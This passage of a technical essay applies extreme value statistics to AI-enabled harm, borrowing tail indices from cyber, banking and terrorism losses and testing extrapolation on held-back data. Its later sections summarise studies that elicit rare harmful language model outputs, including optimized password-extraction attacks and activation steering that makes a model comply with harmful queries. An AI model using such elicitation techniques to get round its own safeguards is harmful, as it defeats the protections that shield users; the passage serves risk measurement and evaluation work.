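Suppose the invented record had 5,000 exceedances over 500 years, all from the same distribution, and Hill's estimate were still 0.8. The 95% interval for ξ would shrink to 0.78 to 0.82. Under a pure Pareto tail, the return period of a $25 billion loss would be between 22,000 and 45,000 years, and the ratio in the theorem's condition would fall from 1.8 to 0.18.

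With a record of this size, the analyst could also detect the three rival models in the table. If the losses came from the GPD with ξ = 0.5, about 180 of them would exceed $10 million, and Hill's estimate from those would be close to 0.54 rather than 0.8. The analyst would have to check this higher threshold, because with the threshold left at $1 million, the extra data would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. The likelihood ratio between the pure Pareto tail and the version with a cutoff at $250 million would typically be in the millions.

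But with 5,000 losses, a cutoff at $2.5 billion would be almost as hard to detect as the one at $250 million was with 50. The largest loss would typically be about $900 million, and the average likelihood ratio would be less than 3 to 1. That cutoff would raise the return period of a $25 billion loss from 31,000 years to about 690 million. The analyst also couldn't use the record to detect a new cause of harm that made the tail heavier beyond the largest loss. To test the curve at $25 billion, the analyst would need losses of about that size, and under the pure Pareto fit the average wait for one is 31,000 years.

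## Borrowing a tail from cyber losses and terrorism

To avoid such a wait, an analyst can borrow the shape of the tail from a better documented kind of harm. The analyst usually keeps the threshold and the yearly number of exceedances from the AI record and replaces only ξ. Most studies of cyber and bank losses report the tail index, 1/ξ, rather than ξ. A smaller index means a heavier tail, and an index of 1 or less means an infinite mean.

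In the invented record, the analyst estimated ξ at 0.8, a tail index of 1.25, and the return period of a $25 billion loss was 31,000 years. Suppose the analyst uses a tail index of 0.7 instead, a typical figure from cyber research. One exceedance in about 1,200 is then larger than $25 billion, and with ten exceedances a year the return period falls to 120 years.

The borrowed index also has to fit the AI losses. With an index of 0.7, about five of the 50 exceedances should be larger than $25 million, and the chance of seeing none is about 0.4%. The invented record has none. Either the record is missing its largest losses, or these losses have a lighter tail than the cyber losses.

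### Cyber losses without a finite average

The figure of 0.7 goes back to Maillart and Sornette (2010), who in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* measured each cyber event by the number of personal identities lost and found a tail index of 0.7 ± 0.1. The index was stable even though total losses grew strongly until July 2006 and then leveled off, and it was the same for different types and sizes of organization.

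Maillart and Sornette explain the tail index by the sizes of the organizations. Under Zipf's law, the share of organizations above a given size is inversely proportional to that size. They found that the largest possible loss grows as the organization's size to the power of 1.3. If every loss were the largest possible for the organization's size, the tail index would be 1/1.3, or 0.77, which is within their margin of error. Anyone borrowing the index for AI harm can therefore check whether the worst AI failures grow with organization size in the same way.

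The number of lost identities doesn't measure the loss in dollars, however. Eling and Wirfs (2019), in *What are the actual costs of cyber risk events?*, took cyber losses with known costs from a database of operational losses and used peaks over threshold to separate "cyber risks of daily life" from "extreme cyber risks". Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2024), in *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models*, cite this work for tail indices of 0.6 to 0.7. These correspond to a ξ of about 1.4 to 1.7, so the mean is infinite.

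Other records of dollar losses make it less certain that the mean is infinite. In *Time dynamics of cyber risk*, Eling, Ibragimov and Ning (2023) compared three databases. Advisen and SAS give dollar losses for some or all events, while the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse counts breached records. The table shows estimates from the method they prefer for most of the data, a regression of the logarithm of each loss's rank on the logarithm of its size.

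| Database and type of event | Unit | Exceedances | Tail index (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisen, malicious | dollars | 87 | 0.90 (0.63 to 1.17) |
| Advisen, negligent | dollars | 34 | 0.64 (0.33 to 0.94) |
| SAS, malicious | dollars | 67 | 0.97 (0.64 to 1.29) |
| SAS, negligent | dollars | 43 | 1.15 (0.66 to 1.64) |
| Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, malicious | records | 572 | 0.43 (0.38 to 0.48) |
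| Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, negligent | records | 1,218 | 0.50 (0.46 to 0.54) |

For breached records, the intervals are narrow and far below 1. For dollars, three of the four intervals include 1, so those samples can't show whether the mean is finite. The dollar estimates come from only 34 to 87 exceedances, about as many as in the invented AI record. The Advisen data in this study include more than 111,000 incidents, but only 5,789 have a known financial loss. There are many more recorded events for cyber harm than for AI harm, but not many more very large losses with a known dollar amount.

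Eling and colleagues also found that malicious events had grown exponentially over two decades, with no significant change in the distribution of their severity. This supports borrowing the shape of the tail but not the frequency of events. Recent frequencies are also unreliable because incidents entered the Advisen database an average of 836 days after someone first noticed them.

### A few doubtful billions

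The largest cyber losses influence the tail index most, and their reported values are the least reliable. Peters and colleagues note that reported totals of $1 billion or more are often rounded and mix direct and indirect costs. For the five industries with the most events, they compared insurance premiums with and without the largest losses.

Trimming reduced the premium by up to 86% in finance and insurance and up to 99.6% in public administration. Even slight trimming brought the estimate of ξ well below 1 in finance and insurance and in administrative services, but the tail remained heavy in the other three industries. Cyber risk can therefore look insurable or not depending on whether the analyst believes a handful of reports.

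The tail index also depends on the estimator. For the information industry, maximum likelihood gave 0.09 and least squares gave 0.26. Both values are implausibly low for a tail of large losses, probably because both fits start from the industry's smallest loss, one dollar. An analyst who borrows an index should check the threshold used to fit it as well as the estimator.

### What an infinite mean does to expected losses and capital

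Banks met the same problem with operational losses, which come from failures of people, processes and systems or from outside events. *The Modelling of Operational Risk* (Moscadelli, 2004) analyzed more than 47,000 such losses from 89 banks. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, had collected the losses across eight business lines. According to Chen and colleagues, the tail indices for these lines ranged from 0.7 to 1.2. Six were below 1, but only two were significantly below it.

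An insurer normally starts from the expected loss and adds a margin, which is impossible if the mean is infinite. Setting an upper limit on losses doesn't really solve the problem. The table shows the average size of an exceedance above $1 million for a pure Pareto tail, counting any loss above the limit as equal to the limit.

| Upper limit on one loss | Average with tail index 0.7 | Average with tail index 1.25 |
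|---|---|---|
| $250 million | $15 million | $4.0 million |
| $25 billion | $67 million | $4.7 million |
| $100 trillion | $830 million | $5.0 million |
| none | infinite | $5.0 million |

With an index of 1.25, the choice of limit hardly affects the average once the limit is high, but with an index of 0.7 the average depends mostly on the limit, which the analyst has to choose without data. Chen and colleagues warn that cutting off the tail, or replacing its far end with a lighter one, often makes the results vary greatly with the method.

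Past averages don't help either, because they tend to keep growing as more losses are recorded. With an index of 0.7, a record with ten times as many losses typically has an average 2.7 times as large. An insurer that set its premiums by the average of the past ten years would usually find them too low over the next hundred.

Capital requirements remain finite because they can use a quantile instead of a mean, but they are extremely sensitive to the index. Suppose a firm has ten losses above $1 million a year and wants enough capital to cover a once-in-1,000-years loss. It needs about $2.2 billion if the index is 1.2, and about $520 billion if the index is 0.7. Both indices are within the range of Moscadelli's business lines. *I rischi operativi tra Pillar 1 e Stress Test* (Moscadelli, 2016) reports that the Basel Committee was planning to abolish the approach that let banks set this capital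 with their own models.

Diversification can also increase risk. Insurers usually reduce risk by holding small shares of many independent losses. Chen and colleagues prove that for independent Pareto losses with an infinite mean, spreading raises the chance that the total exceeds any given amount. For example, an insurer could cover one whole loss or a tenth of each of ten. Covering the tenths makes a very large payout about twice as likely if the index is 0.7, but about 44% less likely if it is 1.25. A similar result holds for losses with an upper limit if the limit is high enough, so the fact that the world's wealth is finite doesn't by itself restore the benefit of diversification.

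Peters and colleagues found the same effect in simulations based on their cyber data. They divided the extreme losses of a portfolio spread over five industries by the average of the industries' separate extreme losses. The ratios ranged from about 1.3 to 1.9, whereas a ratio below 1 would mean that pooling reduced the risk. Eling and colleagues see heavy tails as one reason insurers mostly offer less than $1 million of cyber cover.

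An analyst can still report quantities that don't require a mean. Moscadelli used the median shortfall, the median of the losses above a high threshold. With an index of 0.7, half of all losses above $100 million exceed about $270 million. For AI-enabled harm, the probability of exceeding a stated severity is also well defined, though hard to estimate.

### Cyber kittens

Insurers worry most about a single cause that hits many companies at once, such as a faulty software update. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, September 2026) estimates how often such events should occur at sizes far beyond anything in its data. In the paper, an event with at least two victim organizations is a "cyber cat" if it costs the economy $1 billion or more, and a "cyber kitten" if it costs less. The appeal to "other carriers and re-insurers" to repeat the analysis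 suggests that Henderson and colleagues work for an insurer, which would benefit if cyber risk looked more insurable.

They built their record from insurance claims made between 2020 and 2024:

1. A language model labeled each claim as isolated or as part of a wider event, and named the event. In a manual check, the researchers found four errors among 300 claims linked to wider events and none among 300 isolated ones.
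2. They kept events with at least two victims. This left more than 150 kittens with over 5,000 claims, plus four cats: MOVEit, Change Healthcare, CDK Global and CrowdStrike.
3. They measured each event by its number of victims, giving more weight to claims from years with fewer claims overall.
4. They fitted a power law with the method of Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, and repeated the fit on 10,000 resampled versions of the data.

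The density exponent is 1.74, so the tail index is 0.74 and the mean is infinite. The power law passed the goodness-of-fit test with a p-value of 0.52. Events ten times as large are about 5.5 times as rare, so each tenfold range of sizes adds about 1.8 times as much to the expected yearly total as the range below it.

The next table gives the return periods, averaged over the resampled fits. MOVEit, a mass data theft in 2023, was the largest event in the data.

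| Size relative to MOVEit | Mean return period | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 years | 2.9 years |
| 10 | 28 years | 40 years |
| 100 | 206 years | 621 years |
| 250 | 474 years | 1,904 years |
| 1,000 | 906 years | 4,486 years |

At 100 times MOVEit, the standard deviation is three times the mean, so a few very long return periods raise the average. If the 10,000 values are roughly lognormal, their median is about 65 years, and averaging the yearly rates would give a return period of about 20 years. Henderson and colleagues describe their results as worst-case bounds, but the 206-year mean isn't a bound even if the power law is correct.

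The mean return period of 906 years printed for an event 1,000 times the size of MOVEit appears to be a mistake. In an average over power laws, the return period can't grow more slowly at larger sizes than at smaller ones. Given the values at 100 and 250 times, the mean at 1,000 times should be at least 1,670 years. The printed figure is about what the other rows imply for an event 500 times the size of MOVEit.

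The power law itself is also in doubt. A lognormal and a power law with an exponential cutoff both fitted slightly better on average, though not significantly. Either could make the largest events orders of magnitude rarer, as with the four curves compared earlier. Henderson and colleagues kept the pure power law because they wanted a worst case.

Another difficulty is that they fitted victim counts rather than dollar losses. They had good reasons, since insurance payments leave out losses below the deductible and above the policy limit, and many claims were still open. To estimate dollar losses, they treated MOVEit as a $2 billion event and assumed that 100 times the victims would mean 100 times the loss, or $200 billion. But victim counts are only loosely related to losses. All four catastrophes were among the ten events with the most victims, yet CrowdStrike, the costliest at $1.7 billion,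 ranked third by victims and CDK Global ranked seventh.

If losses grow more slowly than the number of victims, the dollar tail is lighter than the victim tail. For example, if the loss is proportional to the number of victims to the power of 0.7, the tail index in dollars is 0.74/0.7, or 1.06, and the mean is finite. A loss 100 times as large would then take about 720 times as many victims, and its return period would be about four times as long as if losses were proportional to victims. Eling and colleagues found lighter tails for dollars than for breached records, which suggests that losses grow more slowly than victim counts. But if large events cause knock-on losses that small ones don't, the dollar tail could be heavier.

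Henderson and colleagues compared one prediction with history. Their fit gives a return period of 28 years for an event ten times the size of MOVEit. If MOVEit's losses are taken to be $1 billion, a list of past cyber catastrophes contains nine events of at least $10 billion between 1998 and 2026. If the true return period were 28 years, the chance of nine or more in that time would be about one in a million.

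They explain the gap in two ways. First, 82% of the losses on the list occurred from 1998 to 2004, and only three of the nine events came later. Second, the link between victims and dollars is inexact. With CrowdStrike's $1.7 billion as the starting point instead, only one event since 2005 is ten times as large, which agrees with the prediction. This is a reasonable defense of the fit for recent years, but it weakens the extrapolation. If catastrophes became so much rarer within three decades, an analyst has little reason to expect the conditions of 2020–2024 to last for 206 years.

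### A terrorist attack as deadly as 9/11

Terrorism is a natural place to look for a tail in deaths. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, asked how likely it was that at least one attack between 1968 and 2007 would be as deadly as the attack on New York on September 11, 2001, which killed 2,749 people by their count. They removed 9/11 from their database of 13,274 deadly attacks and fitted several models to 10,000 resampled versions of the rest. The largest remaining attack was a truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, which killed about 500 people.

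| Model of the tail | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law above 10 deaths | 30% | 20% to 41% |
| Power law, threshold estimated each time | 35% | 18% to 67% |
| Stretched exponential above 10 deaths | 19% | 12% to 27% |
| Lognormal above 10 deaths | 11% | 6% to 17% |

The estimates differ by a factor of three, and all of them support the conclusion that 9/11 was not a statistical outlier. They are this close because the extrapolation is short. An attack of that size had already happened, and even with 9/11 left out of the data, the fit only has to extend to 5.5 times the largest remaining event. The fit also uses roughly 1,000 attacks with at least ten deaths. The ratio that limits Weissman's formula is about 0.25 here, compared with 1.8 for the $25 billion loss in the invented example. The study is good evidence that a tail fit can work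 near the largest events in a large record, but it doesn't test an extrapolation to an event 1,000 times larger.

Forecasting was harder. For 2012 to 2021, with 9/11 back in the data, the estimated chance of another attack of that size ranged from 4% to 94%. Much of that range comes from uncertainty about how many deadly attacks there would be each year. The models put the chance at 4% to 12% with 400 attacks a year, 19% to 46% with 2,000 (as in 2007), and 64% to 94% with 10,000. An analyst who borrowed a perfect tail for AI-enabled harm would still need to forecast the number of incidents.

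White (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, objected to predicting rare events from past history alone. Paddock (2013) noted in *Editorial* that others questioned whether attacks are independent and come from one distribution. Clauset and Woodard had already conceded that this assumption can't hold in a strong sense, or over very long periods. In their *Rejoinder* (2014), they argued that the worldwide distribution of attack sizes is surprisingly smooth, which suggests that smaller attacks carry information about large ones. Their argument supports modeling terrorism with a single tail, but it doesn't show that another kind of harm has the same tail.

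Even within terrorism, the tail depends on which attacks the analyst includes. For all attacks, the density exponent is 2.4, which gives a tail index of 1.4 and a finite mean. For international attacks, in which the attackers and the target come from different countries, the exponent is 1.93, which gives a tail index of 0.93 and an infinite mean.

### When a borrowed tail applies to AI-enabled harm

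The table applies the borrowed indices to the invented record, which has ten losses a year above $1 million, and assumes a pure Pareto tail. The terrorism rows treat an index for deaths as if it applied to dollars, only to show the effect.

| Source of the tail | Tail index | Expected losses above $25 million (the record has none) | Return period of a $25 billion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber losses (Eling and Wirfs) | 0.6 to 0.7 | 5 to 7 | 43 to 120 years |
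| Victims of cyber events (Henderson and colleagues) | 0.74 | 4.6 | 180 years |
| Bank operational losses (Moscadelli) | 0.7 to 1.2 | 1 to 5 | 120 to 19,000 years |
| International terrorism (Clauset and Woodard) | 0.93 | 2.5 | 1,200 years |
| Malicious cyber losses, SAS (Eling and colleagues) | 0.97 | 2.2 | 1,800 years |
| Negligent cyber losses, SAS (Eling and colleagues) | 1.15 | 1.2 | 11,000 years |
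| All terrorism (Clauset and Woodard) | 1.4 | 0.6 | 140,000 years |
| The invented record itself | 1.25 | 0.9 | 31,000 years |

The longest return period is more than 3,000 times the shortest. The interval for ξ from the invented record alone gave return periods from 2,000 to 4 million years, a factor of 2,000. The range is therefore at least as wide with a borrowed tail, but the uncertainty now comes from the choice of comparison instead of the estimate of ξ. Analysts have to justify that choice, as do experts any adjustment they make to the borrowed curve.

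The two records must measure the same thing. A tail index for victims, breached records or deaths can't be applied to dollar losses unless the analyst knows how dollar losses scale with the other unit. The definition of an event matters just as much. The Advisen and SAS records mostly describe losses to single organizations, but a $25 billion AI loss would probably combine many losses with a common cause, so the cyber kittens are the better comparison in this respect.

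The AI losses must also be compatible with the borrowed tail over the range where both records have data. The third column of the table is a simple version of this check, and it counts against the heaviest tails. Passing the check is only weak evidence for a borrowed tail, since 50 exceedances are compatible with many tails.

A harder condition to meet is that large events must arise in the same way in both kinds of harm. The case for borrowing is strongest when AI is a tool for a harm that the existing record already covers. Ransomware written by an AI system attacks the same companies, through the same shared software, as ransomware written by a person. Even then, the borrowed tail index holds only if AI changes the number of attacks but not their relative sizes. If AI agents let one group attack thousands of companies at once instead of dozens, the largest events would grow more than typical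 ones and the index would be wrong. For harms without a close counterpart, such as a faulty model release that misleads millions of users, it's unclear which record to borrow from.

Risks that sound similar can behave differently. Eling and colleagues define cyber risk as a kind of operational risk, but Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2024), in *Cyber Risk Taxonomies*, found that treating it that way didn't forecast the severity of cyber losses satisfactorily. They fitted GPDs to five years of losses at a time and compared the forecasts with the following year's losses. Models that used the type of cyber event often did no better than models with randomly assigned types. The tests had limited power and may have missed real differences between types, but the results give little support for choosing a tail by category alone.

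Finally, the other record should include events about as severe as the one in question, and borrowing can help most when it does. The list of cyber catastrophes includes nine events of roughly $10 billion or more, so for AI-enabled cyberattacks a loss of $25 billion is close to losses that have already occurred, even though it is 1,000 times the largest loss in the invented AI record. Neither the cyber record nor the terrorism record has an event comparable to a loss of $25 trillion or an attack that kills millions, so the analyst would still have to extrapolate, using borrowed data instead of their own.

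## Testing extrapolation on data held back

An analyst can check how well a tail fit extrapolates by holding back part of the record, fitting the tail to the rest, and scoring the fit's predictions of the part held back. Unlike a goodness-of-fit test, this compares the curve with losses that were not used to fit it.

An analyst can split the record by time, fit the tail to the earlier losses and use it to predict the later ones. Henderson and colleagues did something similar when they compared their cyber fit with a list of past catastrophes. A split by time also shows whether conditions have changed, so the analyst should score the number of exceedances separately from their sizes. Otherwise, growth in the use of AI could look like an error in ξ.

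The other option is to split by size, fitting the tail to losses below some cut v and predicting those above it. Simply deleting the larger losses would make the tail look as if it ended at v. Instead, the analyst enters each of them as "at least v". For a pure Pareto tail, Hill's estimate then becomes

ξ̂ = (1/j)·Σ log(min(xᵢ, v)/u),

where j is the number of exceedances below v and the sum still runs over all k exceedances. The larger losses count, but their exact sizes don't affect the fit.

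### How long a step the invented record can test

The least demanding test holds back one observation at a time, as the method for averaging over thresholds does. In *Cross-validatory extreme value threshold selection and uncertainty*, Northrop, Attalides and Jonathan (2015) applied that method to the peak wave heights of 628 storms in the North Sea and 315 in the Gulf of Mexico. They averaged each prediction over many plausible values of the GPD's parameters, because a single fit with a negative ξ can give the omitted storm a probability of zero, which would rule out a threshold on the basis of one storm.

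Only leaving out the largest event tests extrapolation beyond the data. In a pure Pareto tail with ξ = 0.8, as in the invented record, the largest loss is typically 1.7 times the second largest, so this test usually extrapolates to less than twice the largest loss left in the data.

Holding back more losses tests the fit further beyond the data used to make it. For example, an analyst could fit the tail to the first year's ten exceedances and predict the largest loss of the next four years. The largest of ten losses is typically about $9 million and the largest of 40 is about $26 million, so the test would extrapolate to a loss about three times as large. But ten exceedances are only half the working minimum of 20.

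If the analyst splits the data by size at $2.5 million, about 34 exceedances fall below the cut and 16 above it. The analyst could then predict how many losses reach $25 million, a tenfold step. The pure Pareto forecast is 0.9 losses, with a range of about 0.2 to 2 from the uncertainty in ξ. The invented record has one such loss, which is consistent with the forecast, but none or two would be as well. The GPD with ξ = 0.5 and the lognormal from the earlier comparison both predict about 0.3. A tenfold step is therefore about the longest the analyst can test, and even that test is weak.

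The held-back data cannot test a thousandfold extrapolation, from $25 million to $25 billion. Over five years, the pure Pareto tail predicts 0.00016 losses above $25 billion and the GPD predicts 0.0000004. The record has none, which is consistent with both forecasts. It would take about 93,000 years without such a loss to reject the Pareto forecast at the 5% level.

The analyst would learn little about losses above $25 million by instead testing a thousandfold step lower down, from $25,000 to $25 million. The pure Pareto tail, extended down to $25,000, implies about 5,000 losses above that level, but the record has only 300 incidents of any size. Either the power law doesn't hold for these smaller losses or most of them are missing from the record.

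### Choosing a score

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by giving the distribution they believe. One proper rule is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability or density the forecast gave to the outcome. Another popular choice, the continuous ranked probability score, requires a finite mean, so it's unsuitable if ξ might be 1 or more.

However, no proper score can reliably identify the tail index. Suppose that exceedances come from a pure Pareto tail with ξ = 0.8, but a rival forecast assumes that one in 100 comes from a tail with ξ = 2. The heavier tail dominates at large enough losses, so the rival forecast has a tail index of 2 and an infinite mean. Its return period for a $25 billion loss is about 1,500 years, compared with about 31,000 under the true distribution. Yet with 50 losses, the logarithmic score would on average favor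 the true distribution by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.01 to 1.

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that under any proper score, a forecast with the wrong tail index can have an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution. Mixing a small share of a heavier-tailed distribution into the true one gives the mixture the heavier tail's index, but its expected score approaches the true distribution's as that share shrinks. It's therefore better to score predictions about severities within the range of the held-back data, such as the chance of a loss above $10 million in a given year.

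The analyst should also score forecasts for years without a catastrophe. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) points out that if people evaluate forecasts only after a catastrophe, always predicting one becomes a good strategy. A forecast that does well on ordinary losses may still do badly on large ones. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) notes that passing the standard calibration checks doesn't ensure calibration in the tail.

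### Forecasting the worst of 90,000 queries

Researchers who study language models can generate far more held-back data than any record of losses contains. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, used such data to test extreme value extrapolation in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They wanted to predict from a small test how a model would behave once many more people used it.

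A model's responses vary at random, so even a query that it normally refuses has some small chance p of producing an unwanted response. Jones and colleagues forecast the highest p among a large number of queries:

1. They measured p for each of 100 to 1,000 test queries.
2. They converted each p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. They took the ten highest scores and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the share of queries above each score.
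4. They extended the line to the score that one query in n should exceed, and converted it back to a probability.

The straight line means the scores have an exponential tail, so fitting it amounts to fixing ξ at 0 on the transformed scale. For example, suppose one query in 100 has a p of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least one in 10,000. On the line through these two points, one query in 10,000 has a p of at least one in 460, and one in 100,000 has a p of at least one in 60.

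For the main test, they chose 19 pieces of dangerous information that models should not provide. They had a language model write 100,000 queries about each, and tested two Claude models from 2024 and the base versions of both. To save computation, they defined p as the probability that the model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, rather than any harmful response. They split the queries into small test sets and separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000, then compared each forecast with the highest p in the larger set. As a baseline, they fitted a lognormal distribution to −log p for all the test queries, not just the ten with the highest p.

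The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for the baseline (a factor of about 250). They were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline, which matters because forecasts that are too low give false reassurance. These results support fitting the tail separately from the bulk of the data.

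The average error implies that if 72% of the forecasts were off by less than one order of magnitude, the other 28% were off by more than three on average. Most of the probabilities were very small, though, and the average error in p itself was below 0.02.

Jones and colleagues also report that 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, but that figure is for a single setting, with 900 test queries and 90,000 held back. It probably comes from about 76 forecasts, one for each combination of 19 topics and four models, because only one such split fits into 100,000 queries. The 72% is the better guide to the method as a whole because it covers all the settings, including forecasts from only 100 queries. Increasing the test set from 100 to 1,000 queries cut the average error for the worst of 10,000 queries from 2.2 orders of magnitude to 1.3.

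The method's advantage over the baseline was larger for two other quantities, as the table shows.

| Quantity forecast | Average error, line through top ten | Average error, lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p among the held-back queries | 1.7 orders of magnitude | 2.4 |
| Share of queries with p above a fixed level | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, with one response per query | 1.3 | 2.5 |

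The longest extrapolation in the main test was from 100 queries to 90,000, a factor of 900. The test queries and the held-back queries always came from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users change their behavior, for example when attackers adapt to the model.

### When the line misses

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) splits the error of the same extreme value method into parts. One part is random noise in the highest test scores, and the distribution of this noise differs between models only in scale. Another comes from curvature, since the true tail may bend away from the line. A third arises when the test set lacks a rare kind of input that appears in the held-back data.

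The test covered eleven language models, using real user prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic. The score was based on the probability that a response begins with an offensive word, and each forecast used 44 prompts. For every model, the median forecast was too low for at least one size of held-back set. At the set size with the largest error for each model, the true value was 5 to 246 times the forecast, with no clear trend from small models to large ones. These are worst cases, so the typical error was smaller.

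With 5,000 conversations to fit and 50,000 to predict, the average forecast was too high for four of five scores, including response length and toxicity. Schwarzer and Niekum suggest that some of these scores have an upper limit, and that the fitted line continues past it. For the offensive-word score on one model, forecasts were too low on average when fitted to 1,000 prompts and too high when fitted to 25,000. An analyst therefore can't rely on the method to overestimate risk rather than underestimate it.

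The hardest problem to fix is a kind of input missing from the test set. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were attacks that the researchers had optimized against it. A test set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a held-back set of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test set contains none, fitting a GPD wouldn't help, because the test scores hold no information about the attacks.

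Schwarzer and Niekum addressed this by retraining the model until its highest scores followed the line. This reduced the squared error on new data by a factor of about 60 in the password experiment and 14 in a navigation game. An analyst of AI harms cannot similarly change the tail of real-world losses.

### Sampling rare behavior directly

Other studies from 2026 use sampling instead of extending a curve. The researchers make rare behavior more common, observe it, and then correct for the increase.

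In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance that a model gives a harmful response to a given query. They altered the model's internal activations so that it complied more often, then weighted each response by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it. This technique, importance sampling, matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. Such estimates are useful because a single response to a query can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of 313 harmful queries when each was asked once, but to 74% of them at least once when each was asked 10,000 times.

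They also ran a hold-out test on 7,725 queries, made up of 25 rewordings of each of 309 originals. They used 30% of the queries to predict the worst case among the rest. If F(τ) is the share of queries whose chance of a harmful response is at most τ, the chance that the worst of n queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n.

The predictions, for which Angell and colleagues cite extreme value theory, were accurate, but the test involved little extrapolation. The held-back set was only 2.3 times as large as the set used for fitting, and a random split puts rewordings of the same query in both sets.

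Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, studied responses that waste computing power by running on too long or repeating themselves. They used sequential Monte Carlo, which works in stages. They generate random prompts, keep those with the most severe responses, create variations whose responses are at least as severe, and repeat. If each stage keeps one prompt in ten, three stages reach behavior with a probability of one in 1,000. They applied this to ten open-weight models and two frontier models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations. The prompts come from an artificial distribution, so Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the probabilities as rates in actual use.

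*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) also uses sampling. According to Angell and colleagues, its experiments measure the readability of text from a model trained on the TinyStories dataset, not harmful behavior.

### From unwanted responses to losses

These studies all estimate how likely a behavior is, or how extreme a response is, across queries from a specified source. Researchers can check an estimate by drawing more queries from that source, and in 2025 they could afford 90,000. The invented record grows by 60 incidents a year, so collecting 90,000 would take 1,500 years, and the source of the incidents would change in that time.

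The studies also don't measure harm in the world. A forecast that the worst query has a one in 60 chance of an unwanted response doesn't cover the consequences. The response might cause no loss or contribute to a loss of $25 billion, depending on who receives it, what they do with it and which safeguards fail. The length of a runaway response is a kind of severity, but it describes the output rather than the damage.

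For a tail fit to AI harms, such forecasts are most relevant to λ, the yearly number of exceedances. If a developer expects use of a model to grow a hundredfold, a forecast of how often it will misbehave could help an analyst estimate how many more incidents to expect. The analyst would still need loss data to estimate ξ.

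## Judging whether far larger harms follow the same law

The 50 losses above $1 million in the invented record gave a return period of about 31,000 years for a $25 billion loss. That figure assumes that a loss a thousand times the largest so far would arise in the same way as the losses on record, which no fit can test. The fitted curve overstates how often extreme losses occur if something limits how large a loss can get, and understates it if a cause that has produced no losses yet can produce enormous ones.

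### Limits on severity

An analyst can add a ceiling, such as the world's population or wealth, to a Pareto tail in two ways. A truncated Pareto tail ends sharply at a limit T. For x between u and T, the chance that an exceedance is larger than x is

((x/u)^(−1/ξ) − (T/u)^(−1/ξ)) / (1 − (T/u)^(−1/ξ)).

A tapered Pareto tail drops away from the power law around a severity c, called the corner, but has no sharp end. It is the "Pareto tail with a cutoff" in the earlier comparison of four curves, where c was $250 million. *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry* (Albrecher and Beirlant, 2025) gives examples of both truncation and tapering. The total value of the buildings in an area truncates losses from a natural disaster, and closer inspection of the largest claims can taper them.

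The table shows how each kind of limit affects the return period of a $25 billion loss in the invented example, with ξ = 0.8.

| Limit T or corner c | Return period, truncated tail | Return period, tapered tail |
|---|---|---|
| $100 trillion | 31,000 years | 31,000 years |
| $250 billion | 33,000 years | 35,000 years |
| $50 billion | 54,000 years | 52,000 years |
| $25 billion | no such losses | 85,000 years |
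| $2.5 billion | no such losses | 690 million years |

A ceiling of $100 trillion, roughly the world's yearly economic output, makes no visible difference. A limit matters for this question only if it is below about ten times $25 billion.

Some records do contain signs of a limit. Albrecher and Beirlant plotted Germany's yearly flood losses from 1980 to 2013 as a share of the value of its buildings. The plot follows a Pareto line at first but bends away from it for the 15 worst years, and they estimate a limit of 0.28% of that value. They also describe a statistical test for such a limit, known as truncation, but the test can only detect one low enough to affect the losses already on record.

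Earthquake records have badly misled seismologists about such limits. Seismic moment, a measure of an earthquake's size that is roughly proportional to its energy, grows about 32-fold with each whole step in magnitude. Japan's official hazard map put the largest earthquake expected off the Tohoku coast at about magnitude 7.7 (Kagan and Jackson, 2011, *Tohoku earthquake*). The earthquake of March 2011 had a magnitude of 9.1, which is more than 100 times the moment. The earthquake and the tsunami that followed killed nearly 20,000 people.

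Kagan and Jackson (2012), in *Long- and Short-Term Earthquake Forecasts during the Tohoku Sequence*, compared two estimates of the corner for that area. The estimate from local earthquakes since 1977 was 7.8, just above the largest of them, and adding the 2011 earthquake raised it to 10.97. The estimate from the movement of the tectonic plates was 9.3 both before and after. Over the long run, earthquakes have to release the strain that builds up as the plates move. Small and moderate ones release too little, so the corner must be high enough for rare giant earthquakes to release the rest. Corral and Serra (2019), in *Time window to constrain the corner value of the global seismic-moment distribution*, found that even the worldwide record, by itself, allows a corner anywhere from 8.6 to 10.2 for a tapered tail, a factor of about 250 in moment.

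An analyst of AI harms would similarly need a limit that comes from outside the loss record. Contracts sometimes provide one. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* considers software vendors that take on their customers' liability up to a cap. A single model failure could trigger claims under every contract at once, but the vendor's total payout can't exceed the sum of the caps. An analyst could calculate that sum without any loss history, but it would limit only the vendor's loss, not the harm to everyone else.

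### War deaths and the world's population

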